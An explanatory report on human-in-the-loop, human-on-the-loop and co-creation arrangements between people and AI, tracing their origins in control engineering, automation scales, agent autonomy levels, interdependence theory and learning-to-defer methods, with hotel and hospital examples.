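# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and co-creation: three ways for people and AI to share work

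## The three arrangements and where their names come from

People and AI systems share work in three main ways. In human-in-the-loop work, a person approves each thing the AI produces before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop work, a person watches the AI and steps in when needed. In co-creation, a person and the AI make one product together, each building on what the other has just done. The "loop" in the first two names came from control engineering through military use. Co-creation has a separate history in research on computers as partners.

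A hotel that gets two hundred emails a day could share its writing with an AI system in three ways. With a human in the loop, the system drafts a reply to each email, and the receptionist reads the draft before sending, correcting or deleting it. With a human on the loop, the system answers guests by itself within seconds, while the receptionist watches the outgoing messages and can pause the system. In co-creation, the receptionist and the AI write a text together. If a wedding party went badly wrong and the hotel owes the couple a careful letter, the receptionist might write an opening, ask the AI to word the part about the refund, keep one sentence of its answer, rewrite the opening to match and ask again. By the end, the receptionist might have trouble saying who wrote which parts.

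An arrangement is human-in-the-loop if an AI output takes effect only after a person, the reviewer, approves, corrects or selects it. It is human-on-the-loop if the AI acts by default while a person, the monitor, watches and can interrupt, redirect or stop it. In co-creation, a person and an AI both contribute to one product, and each responds to what the other has made. People are "out of the loop" when nobody approves the outputs or watches the AI, as when the hotel's system answers emails at three in the morning while the front desk is empty.

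### From the control loop to the battlefield

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and decides what to do, and an actuator carries out the decision, which changes what the sensor measures next. In a heating system, these parts are the thermometer, the thermostat and the boiler. A person can also be the controller, as a driver is when steering by eye. The driver is then literally in the loop, because no signal reaches the wheels without them.

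At MIT, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, computers were getting smaller and cheaper, and nobody could yet build a robot that would work alone on the seabed. The compromise was "supervisory control", in which the machine runs its own loop of sensing and acting for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person at a distance monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over the controls. Engineers now remember the work mostly for its scale of degrees of automation.

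T. L. Brooks, in the same laboratory, was building a system of this kind, called SUPERMAN. An operator could program its arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm would grip the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and check the force. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on and the arm repeated the steps. If not, the arm carried the nut to a box. Once the operator had saved the program, one button ran the whole job. Today that operator would be described as on the loop, because they could still take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

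The phrase appears in the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which lists "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control. The plan also uses "loop" for the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. It predicts that by 2047 machines will complete this cycle in microseconds or less, too fast for a person to take part. People would therefore move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor how the aircraft carried out certain decisions and could override it or change its level of autonomy mid-mission. Staffing was another motive, since one pilot could then direct many aircraft.

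Three years later critics of such weapons took up the same words. *Losing Humanity* (2012), written by Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, sorted robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The two groups wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", in which they included on-the-loop weapons too, if supervision could be so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer they cited, favoured autonomous weapons but also thought that an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp" would not provide effective oversight.

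The Pentagon's 2012 policy divided weapons up differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a later briefing that the policy calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and treats it as one type of autonomous weapon system, rather than as a separate category.

### From symbiosis to co-creation

The idea of a partnership between person and computer is older than this military usage. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took as a model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae depend on the tree for food, and the tree needs the insect to reproduce. No such partnership yet existed between people and computers. Some machines extended a person's arm or eye, with the person supplying all the initiative. Others were what Licklider called "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left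 people to do whatever the machine could not. The people in those systems were there "more to help than to be helped". The same is true of some review work today, where a person is involved mainly because the AI is not quite reliable enough to run without one.

Licklider wanted computers to help with problems that nobody can fully state in advance. A person would try something, the computer would turn up a flaw or an unexpected consequence, and the person would try something else. Part of the motivation came from a small self-study in 1957, in which Licklider logged working hours and found that about 85 per cent of "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. A study of one person proves little, as Licklider admitted, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.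 Computers would do the routine work in between, along with some elementary evaluation and pattern-matching in a clearly secondary role. Licklider did not think the partnership would last for ever, because machines would probably outdo the human brain in most things eventually. That might take 10 years or 500.

Co-creation, as the term is now used, keeps the back-and-forth but loosens the hierarchy. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, traces the idea from Licklider through later studies of how people work with machines to research on computational creativity. Much of the earlier creativity research asked whether a program could be creative on its own, and judged it by the picture or poem it produced. Later systems, such as the Drawing Apprentice, improvised and took turns with a person. Under the definition in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025), a person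 and an AI system "work together" only if each influences and adapts to the other. The term is now common in the field. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, surveyed the area after running a workshop on it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Davis also holds that intelligence and meaning arise in the interaction itself, not only inside the person or the machine. The definition of co-creation doesn't require this, so a reader who doubts it can still find the term useful for describing what the receptionist did with the wedding letter.

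### Two common confusions

In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" often refers to people who help to build the model. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe several versions. In active learning, the model selects examples it is uncertain about and people label them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people state which of a model's outputs they prefer, and developers train the model towards those preferences. Neither role involves overseeing the finished model's decisions. For example, a radiologist who labels scans for training has no say over the scans that the system reads later.

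Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suggest asking anyone who uses the phrase whether they mean learning or decision-making. They grant that training can be a real loop, since people's feedback on one round shapes the next, but point out that nobody designed it to provide oversight. Sometimes the same person both helps train the system and makes decisions. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an intrusion-detection system in which security analysts investigate the alerts that the system ranks highest, and their findings then adjust the ranking. A claim about "the human in the loop" there could concern either role.

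The word "supervisory" causes the other confusion. Sheridan's supervisory control covers much of what people now call on-the-loop, and Scaraggi and colleagues likewise give their on-the-loop person a supervisory role, taking over only after a failure or an unexpected event. But many writers also speak of "supervising" an AI when they mean signing off each output, which is in-the-loop review. Wilson and colleagues reproduce a drawing of supervisory control by Sheridan's group and caption it a real "human in the loop" system, although the person in it monitors and steps in only intermittently. Supervisory control also doesn't match on-the-loop exactly, because it includes machines that carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next.

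*A Multi-Dimensional Development and Deployment Framework for Hybrid Intelligence* (Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues, 2023) defines the terms differently. There, on-the-loop means a heavily automated process in which an operator judges the machine's output, and in-the-loop means that human judgment runs all through the task. The receptionist who approves every finished draft is in the loop by the definition given above, but would probably be on the loop in this framework.

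### Whether all three count as collaboration

Writers often file everything described so far under "collaboration". Scaraggi and colleagues, for instance, treat in-the-loop and on-the-loop as two architectures for human-AI collaboration. Schleiger, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, set a higher bar. Working at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they drew three criteria for "collaborative intelligence" from earlier descriptions:

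- Complementarity: the person and the AI combine different strengths to get a result that neither could reach alone. This rules out cases where the person is only teaching the AI to do the job by itself later.
- A shared objective: both work towards the same end, and their contributions merge in one output. A simple division of labour does not qualify, and neither does a transaction.
- Sustained interaction: the two sides exchange information over time and adapt to changes in the task and in each other. A single question and answer is too little.

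They then searched databases for real applications described in academic and other literature from 2012 to 2021. The search returned 1,250 documents. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they had 470 to assess in full. They excluded 448 of those for failing at least one criterion and could not obtain another three. The remaining 19 documents described 16 applications, most of them prototypes and half of them creative tools. One was Wordcraft, a story editor from Google in which a writer can ask the AI to extend a plot, elaborate on a detail or fill a gap. Another, for factories, used wearable sensors to track a worker's physical and mental load and suggested how the worker and a robot should set up the job between them.

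Sixteen is a small number, but it is a poor guide to the present because the search stopped at the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who spends an hour revising a document with a chatbot now has a kind of sustained interaction that only a few specialised systems offered then. The count also depends on how complementarity is defined. Schleiger and colleagues first describe it as the goal of the interaction, but their screening required the pair to actually do better than either the person or the AI alone. Under that stricter definition, a system can't be called collaborative intelligence until someone has measured the performance of the person, the AI and the two together. This report uses the looser definition, joint work meant to achieve more than either could alone, which is easier to apply.

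Even on the looser reading, much approval and monitoring work does not count as collaboration. A reviewer who approves a finished output and moves on to the next has completed a transaction. A monitor may go a whole shift without exchanging anything with the system, and may be there to prevent harm rather than to improve the result. Some review would count, such as an editor sending a draft back with comments four times, but that work is close to co-creation. The label "collaborative" is therefore contested for the two loop arrangements and fits co-creation best.

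### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues prefer to drop the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors to the controller and instructions flow back out to the actuators, so the path returns to where it began. They find no such return path in a system that makes decisions about people. When a bank scores a loan application, the data come from the applicant, a credit agency and the bank's own records. The decision does not routinely go back to each of those sources, so a loan officer who confirms the score is one step in a linear process.

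They also think the phrase sounds reassuring because of its everyday meaning. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague receives information, usually with no expectation of acting on it, whereas a control loop is for action. A reader told that a system has a human in the loop cannot tell which is meant, or what the person sees, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. This vagueness allows "humanwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing for wording that puts a system in the best light. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company has a reason to mention a human somewhere in the process and leave it at that.

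The point about the return path seems right for one-off decisions like the loan. It is weaker for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. This is a loop in the engineer's sense, and a person can take part in it or supervise it from outside. The complaint about vagueness applies in both cases, but it supports defining the terms as much as abandoning them. Wilson and colleagues list, as one of the questions a designer should settle, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction to proceed, which is the difference between having a human on the loop and in the loop. They reasonably treat this as one dimension among many, and it is one that an outsider can check.

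You can tell the two arrangements apart by what happens if the person goes home. With a human in the loop, the hotel's drafts pile up and no guest gets an answer, whereas with a human on the loop, every reply still goes out, including the wrong ones. If the terms depend on who must act before an output takes effect, a company's claim to have a human in the loop can turn out to be false. But even a true claim doesn't mean that the human is useful. A receptionist who approves four hundred drafts an hour is still in the loop, and it would take an experiment to find out how many errors such a reviewer would catch.

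Co-creation is defined by how much each side's next move depends on the other's last one, so this test cannot identify it. The wedding letter also has a human in the loop, because it waits for the receptionist to send it, but another pair of co-writers could have their text go live as they typed.

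## How autonomy and interdependence separate the arrangements

The three arrangements differ in autonomy and interdependence. Autonomy is how far an AI system's designers let it operate without a person's involvement. Interdependence is how much each side's work depends on what the other does during the task. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, so knowing how independently the hotel's email system runs does not tell you how closely the receptionist works with it. Engineers have graded autonomy since the 1970s. The vocabulary for interdependence comes from the study of organisations, and roboticists later adopted it.

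### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of autonomy, from Sheridan and Verplank's undersea report, grades what a computer does in reaching and carrying out a single decision.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job once the person has done all the deciding |
| 2 | Works out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
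| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides they should know |
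| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone |

The important step is from level 5, where the system acts only if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person objects. In-the-loop review is therefore level 5, and on-the-loop work starts at level 6. Level 7 also counts as on-the-loop if the person can still stop the system, but the system reports each action only after taking it, so the person can only prevent the next mistake. That is more tolerable when the mistake is a wrong breakfast time than when it is a large refund to the wrong guest. From level 8 upwards, the person is out of the loop unless they have another way to monitor the system.

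Co-creation doesn't clearly match any one level. Levels 2 to 4 come closest, because the computer makes suggestions and the person chooses. But each level describes a single decision, while the wedding letter took dozens of small ones, some made by the receptionist and some by the AI, and each changed what the next one was about.

### A separate level for each function

A single level of automation also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it, so designers need to choose which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

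Suppose a hotel guest asks for a refund. The system could collect the booking and the emails, calculate that the hotel owes 180 euros, and make the payment once the receptionist agrees. Three of the four functions are almost fully automatic, but the arrangement is still human-in-the-loop because a person must approve the payment. In another hotel, the receptionist might gather and analyse the same information by hand, then type the findings into a program that decides and pays by itself. People do more of the work there, but nobody approves the refund.

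The split also shows that approval at the decision stage protects against bad decisions much better than against bad information. If the first hotel's system missed an email in which the guest accepted a free night instead, the receptionist would see a tidy calculation and have little reason to refuse it.

Models of this kind are safer for describing a design than for predicting what people will do or how well they will work with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by Kaber, another human-factors researcher, agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

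### Five roles for the user of an agent

The ten levels fit AI agents even less well, because one request can set off hundreds of decisions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) graded agents by the role left to the user. They imagined an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. They varied only the agent's autonomy, keeping the model, tools and request the same.

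- Operator (level 1): the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code. It carries out nothing that the user has not requested or approved.
- Collaborator (level 2): the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent might read reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. Both add to a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
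- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and does the work but asks for direction, such as which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit the output directly or take control.
- Approver (level 4): the agent shows its plan without asking for feedback. It turns to the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs a signature for a consequential action.
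- Observer (level 5): the agent does everything and finds its own way round obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot redirect it.

Despite the name, a level 4 "approver" sees only the exceptions, some of which they listed in advance, whereas an in-the-loop reviewer sees every output. The user is in the loop when the level 4 agent needs passwords, but the agent chooses the evidence itself, picking datasets and skipping articles it cannot open. An agent that needs consent for every action is at the bottom of the autonomy scale, with the user as operator. The collaborator's role is the closest to co-creation. The observer can only stop the agent, so they are on the loop in a very limited sense.

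Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, and they can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, doing calculations that nobody looks at. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

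This seems right when a developer wants to limit an agent's autonomy, since even a capable agent can be made to ask first. Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when the developer wants to increase it. A developer can let a poor agent work alone on a hard task, but somebody will soon have to step in. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy reflects this. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, a user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. An agent that never asks for help but often fails would score below the level its designers gave it, so the test partly measures how good the agent is.

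Agents with different levels of autonomy can pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The risks are similar because the approval adds little oversight. Nor can any classification show how much autonomy users actually grant, for instance to coding agents.

### Kinds of interdependence

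The ten levels and the four functions don't measure how much the person and the AI need each other's work. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James D. Thompson named three kinds of interdependence. In pooled interdependence, each worker does a separate part and the results are added together. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives call-centre workers as an example. In sequential interdependence, one worker has to finish before the next can start, as on an assembly line. In reciprocal interdependence, work passes back and forth between them. Later researchers added an "intensive" kind, in which the whole team works on something at once. With one person and one AI, this is hard to tell from the reciprocal kind.

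Thompson was interested in how much effort each kind of interdependence takes to coordinate. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his proposition that organisations try to limit this effort by first placing reciprocally dependent jobs together in a local group with some autonomy. They group sequentially dependent jobs next, and standard rules are enough for the rest. Much the same applies to people and AI. A reviewer can work through a queue of drafts the next day, but a co-writer needs the AI in the same document at the same time, because either may change what the other was about to do.

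Thompson also expected that, where a schedule coordinates the work and nobody fully understands what causes good results, organisations would judge units by whether they fill their quotas. A hotel does this when it judges its receptionist's review work by the number of drafts cleared in an hour, which rewards the receptionist for clearing drafts without reading them.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers on "human-AI teams" by these kinds and by other traits, such as who leads and how members communicate. They found five main types of team, each with its own combination of traits. The teams' work varied widely. In one study, a person and an AI controlled entry to a restricted building by facial recognition, and in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs on an aerial mission. Hughes and Habli therefore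 question whether findings from one type of team apply to another.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, considered Thompson's kinds of interdependence relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working closely on one task. In their method, the designer lists what each step requires, such as recognising or lifting an object, and asks who could do it. A performer may be able to do it alone, do it unreliably, contribute but not finish, or not do it at all. The designer then asks who could help, and whether the help would be indispensable, make the step more reliable or only make it more efficient. Finally, the designer swaps the performer and the helper and repeats the analysis.

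A dependence is "hard" if the work cannot go ahead without it, and "soft" if it only offers a chance to do better. A colleague's reliance on a warning to watch their step is soft, because they would probably have managed without it. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependences.

Each dependence the designer chooses to support may require the two sides to see relevant parts of each other's situation (observability), act regularly enough for the other to plan around them (predictability), and be able to influence what the other does (directability). Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis, which could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. When in doubt, it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time,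 it decided for itself. This required the operator to be able to see the obstacle, the robot to ask dependably whenever it was unsure, and the answer to change the robot's route.

The team tried the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve. To automate the grasping, the engineers recorded a successful attempt as a script and played it back. This failed many times. Neither the robot nor the operator could check during playback whether the robot had hold of the hose. The engineers then played the script one step at a time and displayed each movement before it happened. The operator could now spot a bad grasp, but could only abort and write a new script. In the last version, the operator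 could also change, repeat or skip a step.

In five competition runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention, while 8 failed, and the operator recovered from all 8 by retrying or taking another approach. The team placed first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. These results come from one contest and are reported by its winners, who admit that a creative designer could have devised the same features without the method. The order of the repairs is better evidence than the score, because each repair changed what the operator could see or do, and the final system worked better than the original script with less autonomy.

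### One leaflet, three arrangements

Suppose a hospital wants to offer its leaflet on a blood-thinning drug in Polish. It has an AI translation system and one Polish-speaking translator.

With a human in the loop, the AI translates the whole leaflet, the translator checks it against the English, and the hospital prints only what the translator has approved. The AI has little autonomy to act, however well it translates, because none of its words reach a patient without approval. The dependence is sequential, since the translator needs the AI's draft before checking can begin, and the hospital needs the translator's approval before printing.

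With a human on the loop, the hospital's website translates the leaflet whenever a patient asks for it and shows the result at once. The translator watches the pages as they go out and can correct one, withdraw it or switch off the service. The AI has high autonomy, and on most days neither side depends on the other. But when the system writes "twice a day" for "once a day", it depends on the translator to notice the mistake.

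In co-creation, the translator and the AI write the Polish text together. The AI offers two versions of the opening. The translator likes neither, keeps one phrase and writes something plainer for elderly readers. The AI rewords the next paragraph to match, and points out that the English leaflet tells patients to take the tablet in the evening on one page and with breakfast on another. The translator rings the pharmacist, and they rewrite both passages. The AI has intermediate autonomy, since it proposes and revises text on its own but cannot get far without the translator's response, and the two depend on each other.

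The questions from coactive design have different answers in each arrangement. The AI can translate the sentence about the dose, though not with perfect reliability, and the translator can help. A reviewer needs to see the English sentence next to the Polish one. A monitor also needs a signal that this page, out of hundreds, deserves a look, and a way to withdraw it quickly. A co-writer needs the AI to apply a correction throughout the rest of the text, but not to change sentences the co-writer has already settled.

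Suppose the translator leaves for an hour. As at the hotel, in-the-loop work stops and on-the-loop work continues unwatched, so a patient may read the wrong dose. In co-creation, the AI could fill in the remaining paragraphs, but they would lack the translator's contributions. The translator would come back to an AI draft with a few human sentences in it, and if they read and approved it, they would be doing in-the-loop review.

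| Arrangement | AI's autonomy to act | Interdependence | If the person leaves for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Low | Sequential | The work stops |
| Human-on-the-loop | High | Little, until an exception | The work continues unwatched |
| Co-creation | Intermediate | Reciprocal | The work loses one side's contributions |

If the AI is down for an hour, the reviewer runs out of drafts. The monitor has nothing to watch, and patients get the leaflet in English. The co-writer carries on alone, probably more slowly, and the text again loses one side's contributions. Co-creation is the only arrangement in which losing the AI has roughly the same effect as losing the person.

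Autonomy is lowest in human-in-the-loop work, higher in co-creation and highest in human-on-the-loop work. Interdependence is lowest in human-on-the-loop work, higher in human-in-the-loop work and highest in co-creation, so no single scale can show both orders.

In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025) use a single line of rising autonomy. It has six modes, derived from the published material of three customer-service platforms, and runs from an AI that only assists a human agent to full automation. This helps a manager decide how much autonomy to give the software. But the line has no separate position for close exchange between person and AI, and "cocreation" in the title covers the whole range. They also use different labels, calling mandatory approval "human-in-command" and reserving "human-in-the-loop" for an AI that works alone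 and refers uncertain cases to a person. They also cite a two-axis scheme by Simmler and Frischknecht, which separates how much of the work goes to the machine from how independently the machine does it. Both axes describe the machine, so this scheme would not distinguish co-creation either.

### The case against levels

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, called levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing human-machine teams, largely because they leave out interdependence. The leaflet example supports this, because someone who knew only that the co-writing AI had intermediate autonomy could not tell that the person and the AI were responding to each other all afternoon.

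A broader complaint is that the scales treat autonomy as a single quantity that can increase only if human control decreases. This is often false. The hospital could let its translator choose the Polish translations of forty medical terms in advance and require the website to use them. The translator would have more control over every leaflet, and the website would still publish as independently as before. Human control can also decrease without the AI gaining any autonomy, for example when an approval screen hides the English text from the translator. Designers who believe in the trade-off may not look for the first kind of change or notice the second.

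The complaint is a good reason not to read the levels as a measure of control, but it does not remove the difference between level 5 and level 6. Even with forty fixed terms, the website publishes a leaflet that nobody has read, and somebody at the hospital has to decide whether to allow that. Better tools for the translator only make that decision less risky. The levels still specify who acts by default, and they do this best when applied to one function at a time, but they reveal little about how well the person can steer or how closely the person and the AI work together.

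### Adding initiative and authority

Other schemes keep autonomy and pair it with initiative, meaning who starts the next step. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, crosses the two to get four patterns of work:

- Instruction (low autonomy, low initiative): the person prompts a chatbot, studies the answer and prompts again.
- Delegation (high autonomy, low initiative): the person hands over a self-contained job, such as extracting data from research papers, and checks at least some of the results.
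- Assistance (low autonomy, high initiative): the AI watches the person work and offers small contributions unasked, such as comments on the claims in a newly edited paragraph.
- Co-creation (high autonomy, high initiative): the AI acts as a partner with broad authority and starts things itself.

Weiss thus gives co-creation high autonomy, while the leaflet comparison gives it intermediate autonomy. Much of the disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. For Weiss, it is largely the scope of the task, or how much latitude the AI has. A co-writer that may propose changes anywhere in the leaflet has high autonomy in that sense, but less in the sense of working without a person, because it needs the translator's answer before it can get far. Some disagreement remains, because the AI in Weiss's example of co-creation could work alone for long stretches. AI agents label passages in a set of texts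 and group the labels into themes, the person revises the themes until satisfied, and the agents write the final definitions. Because the person is involved only at that one point, the process looks more like a series of separate steps with a good check between them than like two people working together.

Initiative helped when the leaflet's co-writer pointed out the contradiction about evening and breakfast without being asked. A chatbot that only answers prompts might have translated both instructions faithfully. But initiative doesn't separate the two loop arrangements, because an AI that drafts replies as soon as emails arrive takes the initiative whether or not it also sends them. Deciding when a creative partner should speak up is a separate design problem.

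In *MOSAAIC*, Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld (2025) reviewed 172 papers and split control over creative work into three parts. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions. Initiative is the ability to contribute without waiting for a prompt. Authority is the power to decide and to direct the process. Each ranges from full human control to full AI control, with shared control in the middle. An AI that keeps suggesting strokes for a drawing has full initiative but no autonomy if the person may ignore them all. The reverse is true of an AI that writes a whole story from a single prompt and allows no changes.

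Two of the researchers coded six systems from published descriptions. They judged autonomy to be shared in five, which fits an intermediate level of autonomy for co-creation better than the high level Weiss gives it. The exception was Reframer, a drawing tool they called more user-directed than co-creative because the user held all the autonomy, initiative and authority. They judged that ChatGPT shares autonomy with the user, because it chooses how to carry out a writing request, but that the user keeps all the initiative and authority. These are judgments about only six systems, some of which the researchers chose because they already knew them. The codes also describe products rather than models, and a developer could use the model behind ChatGPT to build a writing agent that starts the conversation.

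Only two systems, LuminAI and Shimon, shared authority between people and AI. LuminAI is a virtual dancer that starts moving if its human partner hesitates too long, and Shimon is a robot that improvises on the marimba with human musicians. Issak and colleagues point out that neither produces a finished object. The performance is the product, so nobody has to decide what to keep. With a leaflet, however, somebody has to decide when it is ready for patients. A translator can share the writing of every sentence with the AI and still keep that decision.

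An in-the-loop reviewer also has authority over what takes effect, so co-creation and review can go together, as they did in the wedding letter. They also go together in Cyborg, another of the six systems, which is an improvised theatre show. The actors build a scene with an AI, which writes lines for one performer in response to what the others say, and they respond in turn. Offstage, a human curator reviews the AI's suggestions, sometimes tells it to be funnier, and chooses which lines the performer will speak.

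## Human-in-the-loop: approving each decision before it takes effect

Adding a human reviewer to an AI system does not always reduce errors, because reviewers also overturn correct outputs. This matters more as the AI improves. The result also depends on which cases reach the reviewer, and on whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming their own. Human-in-the-loop review has worked well in breast-cancer screening. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists working with an AI system found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings.

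### The approval cycle

Suppose the hotel's AI system handles refund requests and the receptionist approves them. The work goes through six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The AI proposes an output, such as a refund of 180 euros. The amount may be wrong, or it may be one of several reasonable answers, and the receptionist never sees the others.
2. A rule selects the cases that go to a person. If the receptionist gets only refunds above 50 euros, a hundred mistaken refunds of 40 euros can go out unseen.
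3. The reviewer gets the evidence. It may be incomplete, as when the system missed the guest's email about a free night.
4. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the output. They may pass an error, overturn a correct answer or make a new mistake while editing. The software can also make one choice easier than the others. Wulf and colleagues describe a Salesforce tool that lets staff send an AI-drafted reply with one click or edit it first, and editing takes a lot longer than a click.
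5. The output takes effect. By then the situation may have changed, for example if the guest has already got the money back through their bank.
6. The system logs the outcome. Often the log shows only what the reviewer decided, and nobody finds out whether they were right. If developers then treat every approval as a correct answer, they train the next version on the reviewer's mistakes.

Any refund that skips the receptionist at step 2 has no human in the loop, even if the hotel calls the whole system "human-in-the-loop".

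At step 3, more evidence does not always lead to better review. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more reliable, but people who saw that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations did improve accuracy, apparently by making people more willing to follow an AI that was usually right.

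### Choosing which cases a person sees

The simplest way to choose which cases a person reviews is to set a confidence threshold. The AI attaches a probability to each answer, and a person reviews every case below, say, 95 per cent. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that answers given 95 per cent confidence are right about 95 times in 100. Even then, some wrong answers will score above the threshold and go unreviewed.

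A threshold also ignores how good the person is. A method called learning to defer compares the two sides, and sends a case to the person if

*AI's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review*

The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the hotel 100 euros on average, and the receptionist's time costs 2 euros per case.

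| Request | AI's expected loss | Receptionist's expected loss plus review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about noise | €10 | €4 + €2 = €6 | Receptionist |
| Letter in Finnish | €10 | €25 + €2 = €27 | AI |
| Duplicate charge | €3 | €2 + €2 = €4 | AI |

The AI is equally unsure about the noise and the Finnish letter, so a 95 per cent confidence threshold would send both to the receptionist, who can't read Finnish. The receptionist is slightly better than the AI at spotting duplicate charges, but not by enough to justify the review.

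The idea grew out of research on abstention, in which a model incurs a fixed penalty for declining to answer. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), later researchers made that penalty depend on the human expert's decision. It is hard to estimate the model's loss and the expert's loss for a case that nobody has decided yet. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which decides who handles each case. Both learn from past cases that include the correct answer and the expert's answer. In the basic version, all mistakes count equally and expert review adds no penalty, so the rejector sends a case to the expert whenever the classifier's expected error is higher than the expert's.

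The number of mistakes is a poor target for training because a small change to the model usually leaves that number the same, so it doesn't show how to improve the model. Mozannar and Sontag added "defer" to the possible answers and therefore devised a smoother substitute for the count. They proved that the substitute is "consistent", meaning that minimising it leads in principle to the same rule as minimising mistakes. A setting in their method controls how much the AI's mistakes count on cases the expert gets right. Lowering it focuses the AI's training on cases the expert finds hard, but the method then loses its guarantee of consistency, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022) note in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*.

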